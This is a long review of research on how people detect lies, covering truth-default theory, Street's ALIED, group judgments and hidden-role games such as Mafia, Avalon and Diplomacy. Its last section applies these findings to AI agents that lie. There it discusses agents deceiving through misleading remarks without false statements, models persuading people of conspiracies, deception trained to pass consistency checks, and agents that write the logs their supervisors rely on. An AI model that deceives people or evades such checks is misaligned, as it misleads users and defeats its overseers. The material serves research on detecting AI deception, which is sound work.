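People believe by default until something makes them suspicious. They may notice that the speaker has a motive to lie, hear a warning from a third party, see the speaker behave oddly, or know that a statement is false. *The Brunswik Lens Model* describes two thresholds. A trigger strong enough to reach the first makes people suspicious, and they examine the message. If what they find reaches the second, they conclude that the message is deceptive. If not, they go back to believing.

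The evidence on motives fits this sequence fairly well. *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings* describes an experiment in which people read three statements about sexual harassment. Most of those who had no further information, or who learned that the speaker had no motive to lie, judged all three true. Learning of a motive made readers less likely to believe a statement, unless it was of high quality, in which case they mostly believed it.

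The theory also offers a different explanation of why judges do slightly better than chance. In the signal detection picture, the average lie seems a little more dishonest than the average truth. Levine suggested in 2010 that a few liars might be transparent while the rest show no sign of lying. Both explanations fit the averages. Suppose judges spot the 13% of liars who are transparent and guess about everyone else, answering "true" 61% of the time. They will get 61% of truths right and 0.13 + 0.87 × 0.39, or 47%, of lies, as in the 2006 data. If this is what happens, a judge's chance of catching a lie depends mainly on whether the liar is transparent.

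Other speakers mislead nearly everyone. Levine calls people "mismatched" when their demeanour, the overall impression they make, doesn't fit their actual honesty, as with smooth liars and awkward honest people. An experiment with only a handful of speakers may happen to include several mismatched ones, so its results may not replicate with other speakers.

Levine raised this point against Stel and colleagues, who reported in 2020 that distrust made judges worse. Trusting judges rated liars as more deceitful than truth-tellers (d = 1.07), but distrustful judges did the reverse (d = −0.89 in one study and −2.09 in another). Stel and colleagues thought that distrust led people to rely on false beliefs about cues such as gaze and blinking. Levine replied that those cues are nearly useless, so relying on them should reduce accuracy to chance, not below it. Stel and van Dijk (2021), in *Response*,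 pointed to earlier evidence that distrust makes people think more consciously and that conscious thought can hinder detection. That might explain a fall in accuracy, but for an effect of −2.09, the liars must have seemed much more honest than the truth-tellers, and unusual speakers are the more likely cause.

### The rival account

Street (2015) argues in *ALIED* (the Adaptive Lie Detector account) that people have no default belief. The account divides what a judge can know into information about the particular statement, such as how detailed it is, and general information about the situation or the speaker, such as "salespeople often lie to me". People use the first kind when it is informative and the second when it isn't. Cues to lying are usually weak and most people usually tell the truth, so on this account truth bias is an educated guess that a statement is true. It should become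 a bias towards "lie" wherever people expect lies.

Street cites several findings in support. Police officers, who report expecting most people to lie to them, tend to disbelieve them. When the context favours "lie", people can choose that answer as quickly and easily as "true". And when judges may answer "unsure", truth bias shrinks, as expected if some of the "true" answers were guesses.

Street, Bischof and colleagues tested the account directly. They told 80 people about a trivia game whose players had all denied cheating. The game was invented, so the researchers could set how informative each cue was. Participants learned about four cues, such as a high-pitched voice, over 40 trials each, with feedback after each answer. Each cue accompanied truthful denials between 20% and 80% of the time. The researchers then told half the participants that the game was so hard that most players must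 have cheated, and the other half that it was easy enough to win honestly. In the final 80 trials, participants judged more players from the same cues without feedback.

When a cue was useless, meaning that half the players who showed it were honest, participants judged 67% of denials true if they thought the game was easy and 41% if they thought it was hard. The more informative the cue, the less the context mattered. One of the models that Street and colleagues fitted to the data combines the two kinds of information by Bayes' rule:

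P(true) = VC / [VC + (1 − V)(1 − C)]

V is the share of honest players among those who show the cue, and C is the probability of honesty given the context alone. When V is 50%, the formula returns C, so setting C to 67% and 41% reproduces the 26-percentage-point gap. When V is 80%, the same values of C give 89% and 74%, and the gap falls to about 15 points.

The experiment shows that people can be biased toward answering either "lie" or "truth", depending on what they know. It doesn't show what they do when nobody has mentioned lying, because participants saw the name of a cue and had to choose between "lie" and "truth". By Levine's account, this had already taken them out of the default state.

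Street proposes a test based on the Park–Levine formula. Truth-default theory predicts that accuracy falls as lies become more common. ALIED predicts the opposite when people expect most speakers to lie and the cues are weak. If judges were right about 61% of lies and 47% of truths, their accuracy would rise from 48% when 5% of statements were lies to 60% when 90% were. Accuracy rises this way only if judges are right about a larger share of lies than of truths. In Levine's research, judges have always called more than half of the statements true. But Street's participants who thought the game was hard did lean towards answering "lie", so the reversal seems possible, at least in an artificial task.

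Even a clear reversal might not settle the matter, because a defender of truth-default theory could call the expectation of lies a trigger. Street complains that the theory's list of triggers is open-ended, so anything that makes people suspect a lie can count as one. *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research* (Levine, 2018) makes a very similar complaint about theories that rely on behavioural cues. For instance, when liars show no sign of emotion, a defender of such a theory can say that the stakes must have been too low.

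A more decisive experiment would fix the list of triggers in advance, put people where lies are common without telling them so, and never ask them about honesty. Researchers would watch whether people acted on what they heard or checked it first. If people checked more simply because they had met more lies there, the result would support ALIED. If they went on believing until one of the listed triggers occurred, it would support truth-default theory. Each theory may also be right about a different moment, with Levine's explaining whether the question of honesty comes up and Street's explaining how people answer it. Levine and Street compare their accounts in a joint paper, *Lie–truth judgments* (2024).

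### How people discover real lies

Both theories allow that people can catch liars by means other than watching them. In 2002 Park, Levine, McCornack and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had detected and say how they had found out. Most had learned of it from a third person, physical evidence, a confession, or something they knew that contradicted the lie. Only about 2% had relied solely on the liar's words and behaviour, rising to 11% when the count included students who had combined behaviour with something else. The liars were mostly friends, partners and relatives, and the students often discovered the lie hours, weeks or months later.

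Other researchers have mostly found the same. Sánchez, Masip and Herrero (2021), in *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life*, cite a meta-analysis of four such studies, in which 82% of the clues people reported came from outside the liar's behaviour and 17% from the behaviour itself. However, Sánchez and Masip (2020) failed to reproduce the pattern. Memory may distort answers about old lies, so for ten weeks Sánchez, Masip and Herrero had people fill in an online survey every time they thought they had detected a lie. Many of these discoveries came when the person hadn't been looking for a lie.

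The wording of the question strongly affects the answers. In a later experiment with 158 students, researchers asked some how they had discovered a lie and others how they had come to suspect one. Evidence and confessions accounted for 96% of discoveries and the liar's behaviour for 1%, but behaviour accounted for 43% of suspicions. A second experiment with more closely matched questions found a smaller difference, with behaviour making up 14% of the clues for discoveries and 38% for suspicions. Behaviour may therefore often prompt the search that leads to proof. That would fit truth-default theory, in which odd behaviour is one of the triggers for suspicion.

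These surveys describe how lies come to light, but they cannot count the lies that nobody noticed. People remember a lie as "discovered" when something proved it, so proof is bound to feature heavily in their answers.

### Knowing the situation

Experimenters can give judges the kind of knowledge that people have in daily life. In eight experiments by Blair and colleagues (2010), judges who could only observe the speaker were right 57% of the time, and those who also knew the context were right 75% of the time. For lies about a crime, the context might be where it took place and what the thief stole. For an unbiased judge, this raises d′ from about 0.35 to 1.35, a much larger gain than any from research on behavioural cues. But Street notes that the extra information helped only when the experimenters encouraged judges to attend to it.

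Bond and colleagues (2013) gave judges a decisive clue, namely whether the speaker had an incentive to lie or to tell the truth. Sánchez and colleagues summarise the results:

| What the judges had | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Sight of the speaker | 51% |
| The speaker's incentive | 97% |
| Both | 76% |

Judges who knew the incentive did considerably worse when they could also see the speaker. Street speculates that behaviour gets more weight than it deserves because it is more vivid than an abstract fact about incentives. The 97% depends on the design, because in this experiment the incentive always revealed who was lying. In real life, honest people often have motives to lie too. The result still shows that most people can use a decisive fact when nothing distracts them from it.

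When lies are rare, even judges who are 75% accurate mostly accuse honest people. If they are right about 75% of lies and 75% of truths, and 5% of statements are lies, about 14% of their accusations are correct, compared with 6% for the average judge. They would do better to treat a suspicion as a reason to look for evidence.

### Questioning and training

Interviewers can also draw out evidence by choosing their questions. In the strategic use of evidence, the interviewer at first withholds something they know. Suppose a receipt places a suspect in a shop. The interviewer asks how the suspect spent the afternoon, then whether they went near that street, and only then produces the receipt. An innocent person has no reason to leave out the shop, but a guilty one who doesn't know about the receipt is likely to avoid mentioning the shop or deny having been there, and so contradict the evidence.

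Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) write in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* that people can reach around 70% accuracy with such methods, about the same as with the transcript scoring and mentally demanding interviews mentioned in the previous section.

Psychologists disagree about why questioning helps. Hartwig and Bond want interviewers to strengthen the cues by making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently. Levine thinks cues play no part in accurate lie detection, and that questions work by producing content the interviewer can check or by persuading the speaker to be honest. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports his team's argument that nearly all earlier research was unrealistic because it gave the judge a passive role, while real interrogators ask strategic questions. Street counts experiments that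 Levine and colleagues published in 2014 among the few in which people were almost always right. High accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is correct. To find out, researchers would have to compare the same questions with and without facts the interviewer can use to check the answers.

Repeated questioning helps less than one might expect because liars deliberately tell the same story each time, so the interviewer has to make that difficult. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) used interviews designed to do this, and liars and truth-tellers differed in both their consistency and their use of evasive answers.

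Training people to observe behaviour has produced much smaller gains than knowledge of the context did in Blair's experiments. According to Sánchez and colleagues, the 2016 meta-analysis by Hauch and colleagues found only limited increases in accuracy. In Technology Networks' *The lying game*, Street says training can raise accuracy to about 60%, which would increase d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5.

Some of the gain may arise because any course can make people pay closer attention, whatever cues it teaches. To check for this, Levine and colleagues (2005) gave one group bogus training in useless cues. That group's accuracy did not fall below chance, which is further evidence that false beliefs about liars don't do much harm.

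People can also get better at recognising truths without getting better at catching lies. Santarcangelo, Cribbie and Ebesu Hubbard, in *Improving accuracy of veracity judgment through cue training*, found that people trained on the content of statements recognised more truths than untrained people but did not reliably catch more lies. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2025), in *I Told You So! Verbal Cue Beliefs Are Associated with Truth Detection*, similarly found that accurate beliefs about cues had a small association with recognising truths and none with recognising lies.

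When half of the statements are lies, overall accuracy reaches 60% if either accuracy on truths rises from 61% to 73% or accuracy on lies rises from 47% to 59%. When 5% are lies, the improvement on truths gives an overall accuracy of 72%, while the improvement on lies gives 61%. Getting better at recognising truths spares many honest people from false accusations but exposes no more liars.

Language models have also gained little from instruction in how to detect lies. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) had four models judge 700 human statements, with and without access to writings on one of seven theories of deception. The models were right 54.5% of the time with the writings and 54.6% without them. However, the choice of theory had a large effect on how often they judged statements true. The rate was 88% with truth-default theory but only 32% with the verifiability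 approach, which treats a shortage of checkable details as a sign of lying. The models had only the text of each statement, so they could not use evidence or seek a confession, which Markowitz and Levine consider the two best ways to detect a lie.

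## 2008 to 2022: groups of people looking for the liar among them

Almost every judge in the experiments described so far decided alone. People who wonder whether a colleague or fellow player is lying often talk it over with someone, which might reveal things that each of them missed.

### Groups that judge an outsider

Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley of the University of Chicago tested whether groups detect lies better than individuals in *Group discussion improves lie detection* (2015). In the first two of their four experiments, people watched videos of speakers and judged whether each statement was true or false, either alone or in groups of three that talked before answering. The third used high-stakes lies from *Golden Balls*, a British game show whose prizes sometimes reached £100,000, according to Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying*. The accuracy figures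 below come from Medical Xpress' *New study finds group discussion improves lie detection* (2015).

| Experiment | People judging alone | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6% | 61.7% |
| 2 (new statements, nearly twice as many people) | 53.6% | 60.3% |
| 3 (*Golden Balls*) | 48.7% | 53.2% |

The groups did better each time, by 4 to 8 points. But on the game show they scored 53%, no better than individuals usually do on ordinary lies.

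Groups did better than individuals mainly at detecting lies. Pacific Standard's *Lie Detection Takes a Village* reports that in the first experiment, groups caught 63.9% of lies and individuals 51.2%, while the two were nearly equal on truths. If half of the statements were lies, d′ was about 0.6 for groups and 0.2 for individuals. Greater suspicion can't explain the difference, because it would have made the groups worse at recognising truths.

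Simple averaging cannot explain the groups' advantage either. Klein and Epley also combined the answers of three people who had never spoken to each other, and these artificial groups were right only 54% of the time. If three people are each right 53.6% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, the majority answer should be right about 55% of the time. The mistakes were probably related, since some speakers fool nearly everyone.

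Discussion could help by revealing which member is the best judge, or by prompting members to share useful observations. Klein and Epley designed their fourth experiment around these two possibilities. Identifying the best judge seems unlikely to help much, because people differ little in their ability to detect lies. Sharing observations is more promising, because one person may notice an odd detail in the story and another may know enough to see why it is odd.

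*Individual and small group accuracy in judging truthful and deceptive communication* (Frank, Paolantonio and colleagues, 2004) reported a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. Groups of six discussed ten students' videotaped opinions on the death penalty or smoking in public. The groups were more accurate than individuals at judging lies but not truths. Group members also came away more confident in their own abilities.

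*Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, by Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues, cites two studies in which groups did no better than individuals. Culhane and colleagues tested pairs, and Park and colleagues tested groups of three to six. The second study is weak evidence because the groups judged only two speakers. In a study by McHaney and colleagues, however, groups whose members already knew each other did better than individuals on both lies and truths.

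In Hamlin and colleagues' own experiment, which used virtual groups, 200 people read 16 short accounts of holidays, half of them invented, and judged whether each was true. They then saw the verdicts and reasons of 1, 5, 9 or 13 earlier participants and could change their answers. With 13 other opinions, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 67.9%, and again most of the gain came from spotting lies. The number of opinions made no reliable difference.

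A control group of 50 saw a summary of the account instead of another person's opinion, and its accuracy fell from 61.1% to 58.4%. Hamlin and colleagues compared this group only with the people who saw one opinion, whose accuracy rose by one percentage point, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051). The larger virtual groups improved significantly, but they had no control group that read a similar amount of extra text. The studies suggest that talking to others sometimes improves accuracy by a few percentage points, perhaps as many as eight, and sometimes doesn't improve it at all.

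### When the liar is in the group

All of these groups judged an outsider. In a hidden-role game the deceivers belong to the group, so they hear the others' suspicions, join the discussion and vote on the verdict. Discussion may therefore help less in these games, and bigger groups don't obviously help. Hamlin and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Zhou and colleagues in which groups of eight detected deception within the group no better than groups of six.

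In other ways, the players have an easier task than most people who meet a liar, because they know from the start that someone is deceiving them, and usually how many people are. In terms of truth-default theory, the rules trigger their suspicion.

*Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* (2023) describes 22 group discussions about whom to hire, with 109 participants, in which some members secretly had other aims and the rest had no warning. According to The Debrief's *Unmasking Deception and Disinformation*, the honest members became suspicious in only half of the groups. A group of people and AI agents at work is more like these hiring committees than like a game of Werewolf, where players know that someone is lying, so detection rates from games probably overstate how often people would notice a deceptive colleague, human or machine.

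The rules also permit lying, so a good liar need not feel guilty, and a player on the villagers' side, such as the Seer, may lie to help the team. Catching someone in a lie is therefore a reason for suspicion but not proof that the person is a werewolf.

Players also leave a record that others can check. A werewolf who keeps voting against innocent people will eventually have to explain those votes. Some researchers strengthen this evidence. In the version of *The Resistance* described in *Linguistic measures of personality in group discussions*, players voted once by raising their hands and once secretly on a computer. If the counts differed, the facilitator announced it, so everyone knew that somebody had voted dishonestly, but not who.

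### How often random voting wins

Researchers often report how many games the villagers win, because wins are easy to count. That number has to be compared with how many games the villagers would win by voting at random.

With seven players, two werewolves, no Seer or Doctor, and a kill on the first night, the villagers have to vote out a werewolf on both days:

1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or about 8%

Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, provides a general formula. Let v(n, m) be the villagers' chance of winning when n players, m of them werewolves, are about to vote at random. Then

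v(n, m) = [(n − m)/n] × v(n − 2, m) + (m/n) × v(n − 2, m − 1)

The first term covers a vote that removes a villager, and the second covers a vote that removes a werewolf. Either way, the next round has two fewer players, because someone also dies at night. If m is 0, the villagers have won and v is 1. The answer also depends on the rule for when the werewolves win, which varies between versions of the game.

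| Seven players, two werewolves, random votes | Villagers' chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Kill on the first night, werewolves win when numbers are equal | 1/12 (8%) |
| No kill before the first vote | 8/35 (23%) |
| Kill on the first night, play continues when numbers are equal | 3/8 (38%) |

Villagers who won 30% of their games would be doing very well under the first set of rules but worse than chance under the third. Adding villagers can even help the mafia, because an odd number of players favours it. Migdał calculates that, if votes are random, a single mafioso wins 37.5% of games with four players and 40.6% of games with nine.

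Under the first set of rules, the villagers' chance of winning is the product of their success rates in the two votes. If they picked a werewolf half the time in each vote, they would win 25% of games, three times as many as by chance. To win half their games, they would need to be right about 71% of the time in each vote.

Random voting might seem like the worst the villagers could do, short of voting for the wrong people on purpose. In fact it is the best possible strategy if the werewolves give nothing away. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, proved this for the game without special roles. Their villagers choose whom to eliminate as follows:

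1. With six players left, everyone reveals a number from 0 to 5 at the same moment.
2. The players add the numbers, divide the total by 6 and take the remainder.
3. They add 1 to the remainder and all vote against the player with that number.

One honest player who picks at random is enough to make the result random, and the werewolves can't block it while the villagers have a majority. The villagers can't do better than a random choice, because the werewolves can copy whatever they do by day and become indistinguishable from them.

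The proof leaves out faces, voices and slips of the tongue. If real villagers reliably win more often than they would by voting at random, the werewolves must be revealing something through what they say or how they vote. The difference between the two win rates measures how much of that information the villagers use.

Braverman and colleagues also found that the mafia and the town have comparable chances of winning when the size of the mafia is proportional to the square root of the number of players. In their simulations, the chances were even when the mafia was about 0.64 times the square root, or 64 mafiosi among 10,000 players. So few mafiosi can match a large town because they can only be voted out by day, while villagers can also be killed at night. Under Migdał's approximation, about 10% of the mafia is left when 1% of the players remain.

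Without a detective, Mafia's equivalent of the Seer, a mafia much larger than the square root of the population almost certainly wins in a big enough town. If the town has even one detective, the mafia must be a fixed share of the population to have a comparable chance. The detective helps most by identifying innocent people. In Braverman and colleagues' strategy, the detective secretly sends a list of confirmed innocents to everyone on it, then asks the town to vote the detective out, which proves that the list is genuine. The people on the list can then coordinate as the mafia does.

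The best strategy with a detective is much harder to find. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the first provably optimal one, for a game with one mafioso and one detective. The strategy uses encryption to let the detective choose the first target anonymously. Because the detective never chooses themselves, this improves the town's odds even before they investigate anyone. The town wins half of its games instead of a third with three players, and a third instead of a quarter with four. Brand's result doesn't cover the usual seven-player game, which has two werewolves and also a Doctor. In that game, the village wins 1/12 of the time if votes are random and the special roles achieve nothing, but a careful village could win more often.

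### Identifying the players who deceive

Researchers can also measure how accurately players identify the deceivers, rather than counting wins. For *Investigating the Behavior of Malicious Actors Through the Game of Mafia* (2020), Ibraheem, Gates and colleagues had people play by text and trained a program to tell mafiosi from bystanders. A detection was correct if it assigned a player the right role, whether or not any particular message was a lie. The program was right 70.3% of the time and outperformed the human players.

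The program's 70.3% accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the players it classified were mafiosi. If half were, guessing would score 50%. With two mafiosi among seven players, calling everyone a bystander would score 71%. The comparison with the players is more informative because it suggests that the conversations contained evidence people failed to use. For example, mafiosi tended to speak more than bystanders, even though players who talked a lot were more likely to be voted out.

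The largest human experiments used a game based on *The Resistance*, a close relative of Avalon in which "spies" try to make the villagers' missions fail. A team that included Norah Dunbar and Judee Burgoon ran 95 games with 695 people in the United States, Fiji, Hong Kong, Israel, Singapore and Zambia. Groups of five or six had two spies, and groups of seven or eight had three. Players sat in a circle with laptops and stopped at various points to rate each other's dominance, nervousness and trustworthiness (Burgoon and colleagues, 2021, *Nonverbal Behaviors "Speak" Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure*).

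On average, villagers recognised spies with 42% accuracy in the United States, 55% in Singapore and 23% in Israel. A villager who picked as many players at random as there were spies would be right 40% to 50% of the time, depending on group size, so by that measure only the Singaporeans beat chance. Yet villagers in all six countries trusted the spies less than they trusted players in general, even where they failed to name the right people.

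Win rates also differed much more than detection accuracy between Hong Kong and Israel. Villagers in Hong Kong won 80% of their games with a detection accuracy of 30%, while those in Israel won 21% with an accuracy 7 points lower. The comparison is rough because each country had few games, with nine in Israel. But a village can win without identifying the spies correctly if enough of its missions succeed.

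*How the Brunswikian Lens Model Illustrates the Relationship Between Physiological and Behavioral Signals…* measured suspicion of a player as the percentage of villagers who thought that player was a spy. Suspicion was lowest for players who seemed calm and likeable. This resembles Hartwig and Bond's finding that judges believe people who seem competent and confident, and it suggests that people still rely on such impressions when they know there are spies in the room.

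Checking each statement would have been a poor way to find these spies. Researchers counted the lies in 40 games, and the average per spy ranged from 0.65 in Singapore to 1.83 in Zambia. One talkative player spoke 179 times in a game. Twelve of those remarks were lies and 37 were "misdirections", but nearly three-quarters were neither.

### Picking the real person from three

*To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023) studied judges on the American television show of the same name, who could ask questions, unlike most laboratory judges. Three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and two were impostors. The host read out facts about the real person, four judges questioned the contestants, and each judge then voted. A vote for the real person counted as a correct detection.

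In 150 sessions broadcast between 1956 and 1959, the judges chose correctly among three people 41.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.27, only slightly higher than the 0.20 for people who judge a stranger's statement without being able to ask questions.

The show's payments made the task harder. The three contestants shared $250 for every wrong vote, so the real person also wanted the judges to be wrong, although the rules required that person to answer truthfully. In one session about a swimmer, the real contestant said she hadn't gone to England by boat because she got seasick, but didn't say how she got there. All four judges chose an impostor. Hazra and Majumder think the impostors' detailed answers and athletic looks misled the judges.

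In another session, all four judges were right. They recognised a contestant's Southern accent and matched it to the facts the host had read out. Levine considers this kind of checkable evidence the most useful.

Hazra and Majumder also gave transcripts to language models. When asked directly, GPT-4 was correct 34.7% of the time, little better than guessing. This rose to 39.3%, or 59 correct answers, when it first checked each of the contestants' answers for contradictions with the known facts, ambiguity, overconfidence and half-truths. Ten of the 59 were in sessions where all four judges were wrong.

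### Judging one message at a time

In all of these games, a player's role does not reliably show which of their statements are lies, because deceivers often tell the truth. Peskov and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, dealt with this by asking the players. They studied Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals in which players decide for themselves whether and when to lie. Each sender marked whether a message was meant to be truthful, and the recipient marked whether it seemed truthful. A lie counted as correctly detected when both marked the message as a lie.

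These labels fit the definition of deception better than roles do. A sender who promises support and later changes their mind has not lied, and only the sender knows whether the promise was sincere. But receivers had to judge each message, so the data can't show how many lies they would have noticed unprompted.

Both players in Diplomacy can use the rest of their conversation to judge a message. *Looking Into The Past* (Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha, 2026) tested how much such context helps, using 2,384 messages from 20 games of Avalon between people. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that was already old when the study appeared, labelled each message as true or deceptive, first with the message alone and then with everything players had written before it. A detection counted as correct if it matched the label in the dataset.

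With the earlier dialogue, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5%. Clay and colleagues present this as evidence that context helps. But only 18% of the messages were deceptive, so a detector that called every message true would have scored 82%. Balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths, barely moved, from 52.0% to 52.5%. These two pairs of figures are enough to work out roughly what happened:

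| What the model had | Lies it caught | Truths it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| The message alone | 74% | 30% |
| The message and earlier dialogue | 26% | 79% |

The model went from calling most messages lies to calling most of them true, and it missed far more lies than before. Its d′ rose only from about 0.12 to 0.16, so nearly all of the improvement came from the shift in its criterion.

Context might still help people or a better model detect deception. Clay and colleagues themselves found the messages difficult to label, and labeling errors would make a detector seem less skilled than it is. The model's input was also limited to players' messages, which included information about votes and failed quests only if someone mentioned them. The test therefore left out much of the evidence that Avalon players use to work out who is Evil.

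## What the research on human liars predicts about AI liars

Almost all the liars in the experiments so far were human. If people judge AI agents in much the same way, the results support five predictions:

1. People who judge an AI agent only by its manner or wording will score a few points above chance.
2. The signs that make people suspicious will not be the signs that AI liars give.
3. People with no reason for suspicion will accept most of an AI agent's lies.
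4. Checkable evidence and feedback will make people more accurate, but more talk will not.
5. A group will do better than its members only if they hold different evidence.

Researchers who write about AI have already made versions of predictions 1 and 3, and of the part of prediction 4 about evidence. The rest are inferences from the human experiments.

### Manner and wording

In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkadi (2024) applies research on human liars to "hybrid societies", where people and machines interact. Sarkadi argues that behavioural cues help people detect lies only slightly better than chance, and that a theory of deception in such societies should give more weight to context and to what each party knows.

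The prediction assumes that an AI agent's lies differ from its honest statements about as little as a person's do. In a test with equal numbers of lies and truths, average accuracy would contradict the prediction if it were no better than 50% or reliably above 60%. The upper limit is 60% because fewer than one group in seven did better than that with human speakers.

### The wrong signs

When the speaker is human, people mostly react to the right signs, though too strongly. To predict from this research that they will look for the wrong signs in a machine, one must also assume that they will judge machines by habits they learned from people, such as disbelieving speakers who seem incompetent, sound unsure or give few details. A language model can write fluent, detailed prose whether or not the content is true, so its lies may show few of these signs.

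In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found that a language model was better than people at rewriting lies to sound true, although a text classifier, not a person, judged the rewrites.

In the lens model, Hartwig and Bond's figures for human speakers give an accuracy (as a correlation) of 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93, or 0.21. The last number measures how well the cues judges use match the cues that reveal lying. If it fell to 0.3 for AI speakers, accuracy would be 0.07. Even if the AI's lies were also twice as revealing as a person's, raising the 0.36 to 0.72, accuracy would be only 0.14. To test the prediction, researchers need to measure both how an agent's lies differ from its truths and what judges react to, because low accuracy alone could mean that there was little to notice.

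### Belief without suspicion

Truth-default theory is about deception between people. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine writes that people are typically honest unless they have a specific reason to deceive, and that communication would become slow and difficult if nobody could rely on this. In *Automated Trust* (2026), Levine extends the theory to AI and argues that people's habit of believing leaves them vulnerable to misinformation.

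Applying this research to AI liars assumes that people give machines the same benefit of the doubt as they give other people. In their survey *AI Deception*, Park and colleagues (2023) suggest that some machines may get even more. Many chatbots tend to agree with their users, and people may be less likely to check a claim that appeals to them.

*Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 220 people who had already noticed misleading answers from ChatGPT. Only 8.6% said they always checked its answers, and 44% checked occasionally. After a misleading answer, 54% kept using it, 39% used it less and 7% stopped. The most common problems were oversimplified and outdated answers, so the survey is more about trust in a fallible machine than about lies. It also left out people who had never noticed a problem, and they may check even less.

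Even when experimenters ask them to judge honesty, people accept 53% of human lies, so they should accept considerably more when nobody asks. Hidden-role games can't test this prediction, because the rules tell everyone that someone is lying. In a fair test, nobody would have mentioned deception, and researchers would measure acceptance by whether people act on what an AI agent tells them.

### Evidence, feedback and talk

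With human liars, knowing the context helped judges far more than watching the speaker. For AI output, Levine considers fact-checking the gold standard. Park and colleagues compare detecting AI deception to the work of detectives, who look for inconsistencies in a suspect's story. An investigator can ask an AI system the same question in different words and check whether the answers agree. This might work even better on machines than on people, since the investigator can question several copies of a model without any copy having access to the others' answers.

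Park and colleagues also point out the limits of consistency checks. A deceptive story can be consistent, and training a system to pass the checks might make it a better liar. AI agents can also deceive without saying anything false. In one game that Park and colleagues describe, agents who had secretly killed another player made remarks such as "It's so sad to see that Billy has died," which made the other players less likely to identify the killer. Fact-checking would not expose this, although a researcher who compared many games could see the pattern.

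Evidence helps people detect a deceptive agent only if the agent doesn't control that evidence. A supervisor who checks an agent's report against a log the same agent wrote may learn nothing about whether the report is true.

The case for feedback comes from Street and colleagues' trivia-game experiment, in which feedback taught people how informative each cue was. Most judges of human liars never get such practice. Applying this to AI assumes that the agent's behaviour stays the same long enough for people to learn it, and a new version of the model could make what they learned useless.

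People who converse with a speaker detect lies no more accurately than onlookers, and are more inclined to believe the speaker. This predicts that talking with an AI agent will not, by itself, help people detect its lies. A long conversation may help an AI agent even more than it helps a human liar. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) support the claim in their title, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, with three experiments on 2,724 Americans. They studied persuasion and did not test whether people could tell that the model was misleading them. Asking the agent questions should help when the answers can be checked.

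### Groups with the same evidence

If three people each judge correctly 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 84% of the time. That falls to 75% if they all rely on the same misleading message and make the same mistakes. People with different evidence, such as one who saw the votes and another who saw a private message, are more likely to make different mistakes.

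The word "only" in the prediction is stronger than the human evidence supports. Klein and Epley's groups gained 4 to 8 points from discussion even though all their members had watched the same videos. A similar gain with an AI liar would count against the prediction.

In a mixed group, some of the judges are also machines. *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans* reports that language models judged 67% to 99% of statements true, compared with 59% to 64% for people. GPT-4 did not suspect deception unless someone asked it to judge. Across the 12 studies in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025), the model Gemini 1.5 Flash reached at most 57.7% accuracy on human statements. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. But several copies of any one model will probably make the same mistakes, so their agreement should count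 for little more than one opinion.

*The evolution of deception* more hopefully proposes that artificial agents could neutralise deceptive ones by matching their skill at communication. This would help a group only if its human members listened to the agents countering the deception. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues showed 373 people the verdicts of a fictitious AI lie detector and had them rate the same statements on a 100-point scale from lie to truth. When the detector's verdict was "lie", people's ratings were on average 19 points closer to "truth" than the detector's. When the verdict was "truth", people's ratings were only 5 points closer to "lie". Ratings can only move inwards from the ends of a scale, which might explain some disagreement in both directions but not why people resisted accusations so much more.

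This resistance made people's judgments less accurate. The more accurate detector had a 90% chance of rating a random truth higher than a random lie, while the people it advised had a 76% chance. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overestimate their own ability and are wary of the social consequences of a false accusation. Those consequences may be smaller when the accused is a machine.

### No nerves, no face

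An AI agent may be only a little harder to catch lying than a person. It doesn't sweat or stammer from fear of getting caught, but nervousness is a weak sign of lying that judges rely on too much. Honest agents don't look nervous either, so judges would falsely accuse fewer of them as well as catching fewer liars. The main effect could be that judges rate more statements as true.

Theories of human deception differ on whether a machine would give itself away in some other way. According to interpersonal deception theory, developed by Judee Burgoon and colleagues, liars show more signs of deception when lying takes more mental effort and fewer when they are skilled communicators. Sarkadi translates effort into the number and complexity of operations an agent has to perform, and skill into computing resources or more efficient methods of communication. On this view, a weak model that has to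 maintain a complicated lie might contradict itself, and people would catch fewer liars as models improved. Information manipulation theory 2, by Steven McCornack and colleagues, holds that lying takes no more effort than telling the truth. If so, even a weak model may show no signs of extra effort when it lies.

Jones and Bergen (2024) note in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that language models don't face the social, emotional and reputational consequences that discourage people from lying. A model could keep defending a weak position under pressure that would make a person give in. This persistence might matter more than a model's lack of nervousness, because confessions are one of the main ways people discover lies.

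Losing the speaker's face seems to matter little. Navajas Fernández, Hancock and Jakesch (2026), in *Through the Looking-Glass*, showed 2,000 people short videos of human speakers, half of whom were lying. Some videos were unaltered, some had retouched skin and a virtual background, and in others an animated avatar replaced the speaker. These are the results for participants who saw all three kinds:

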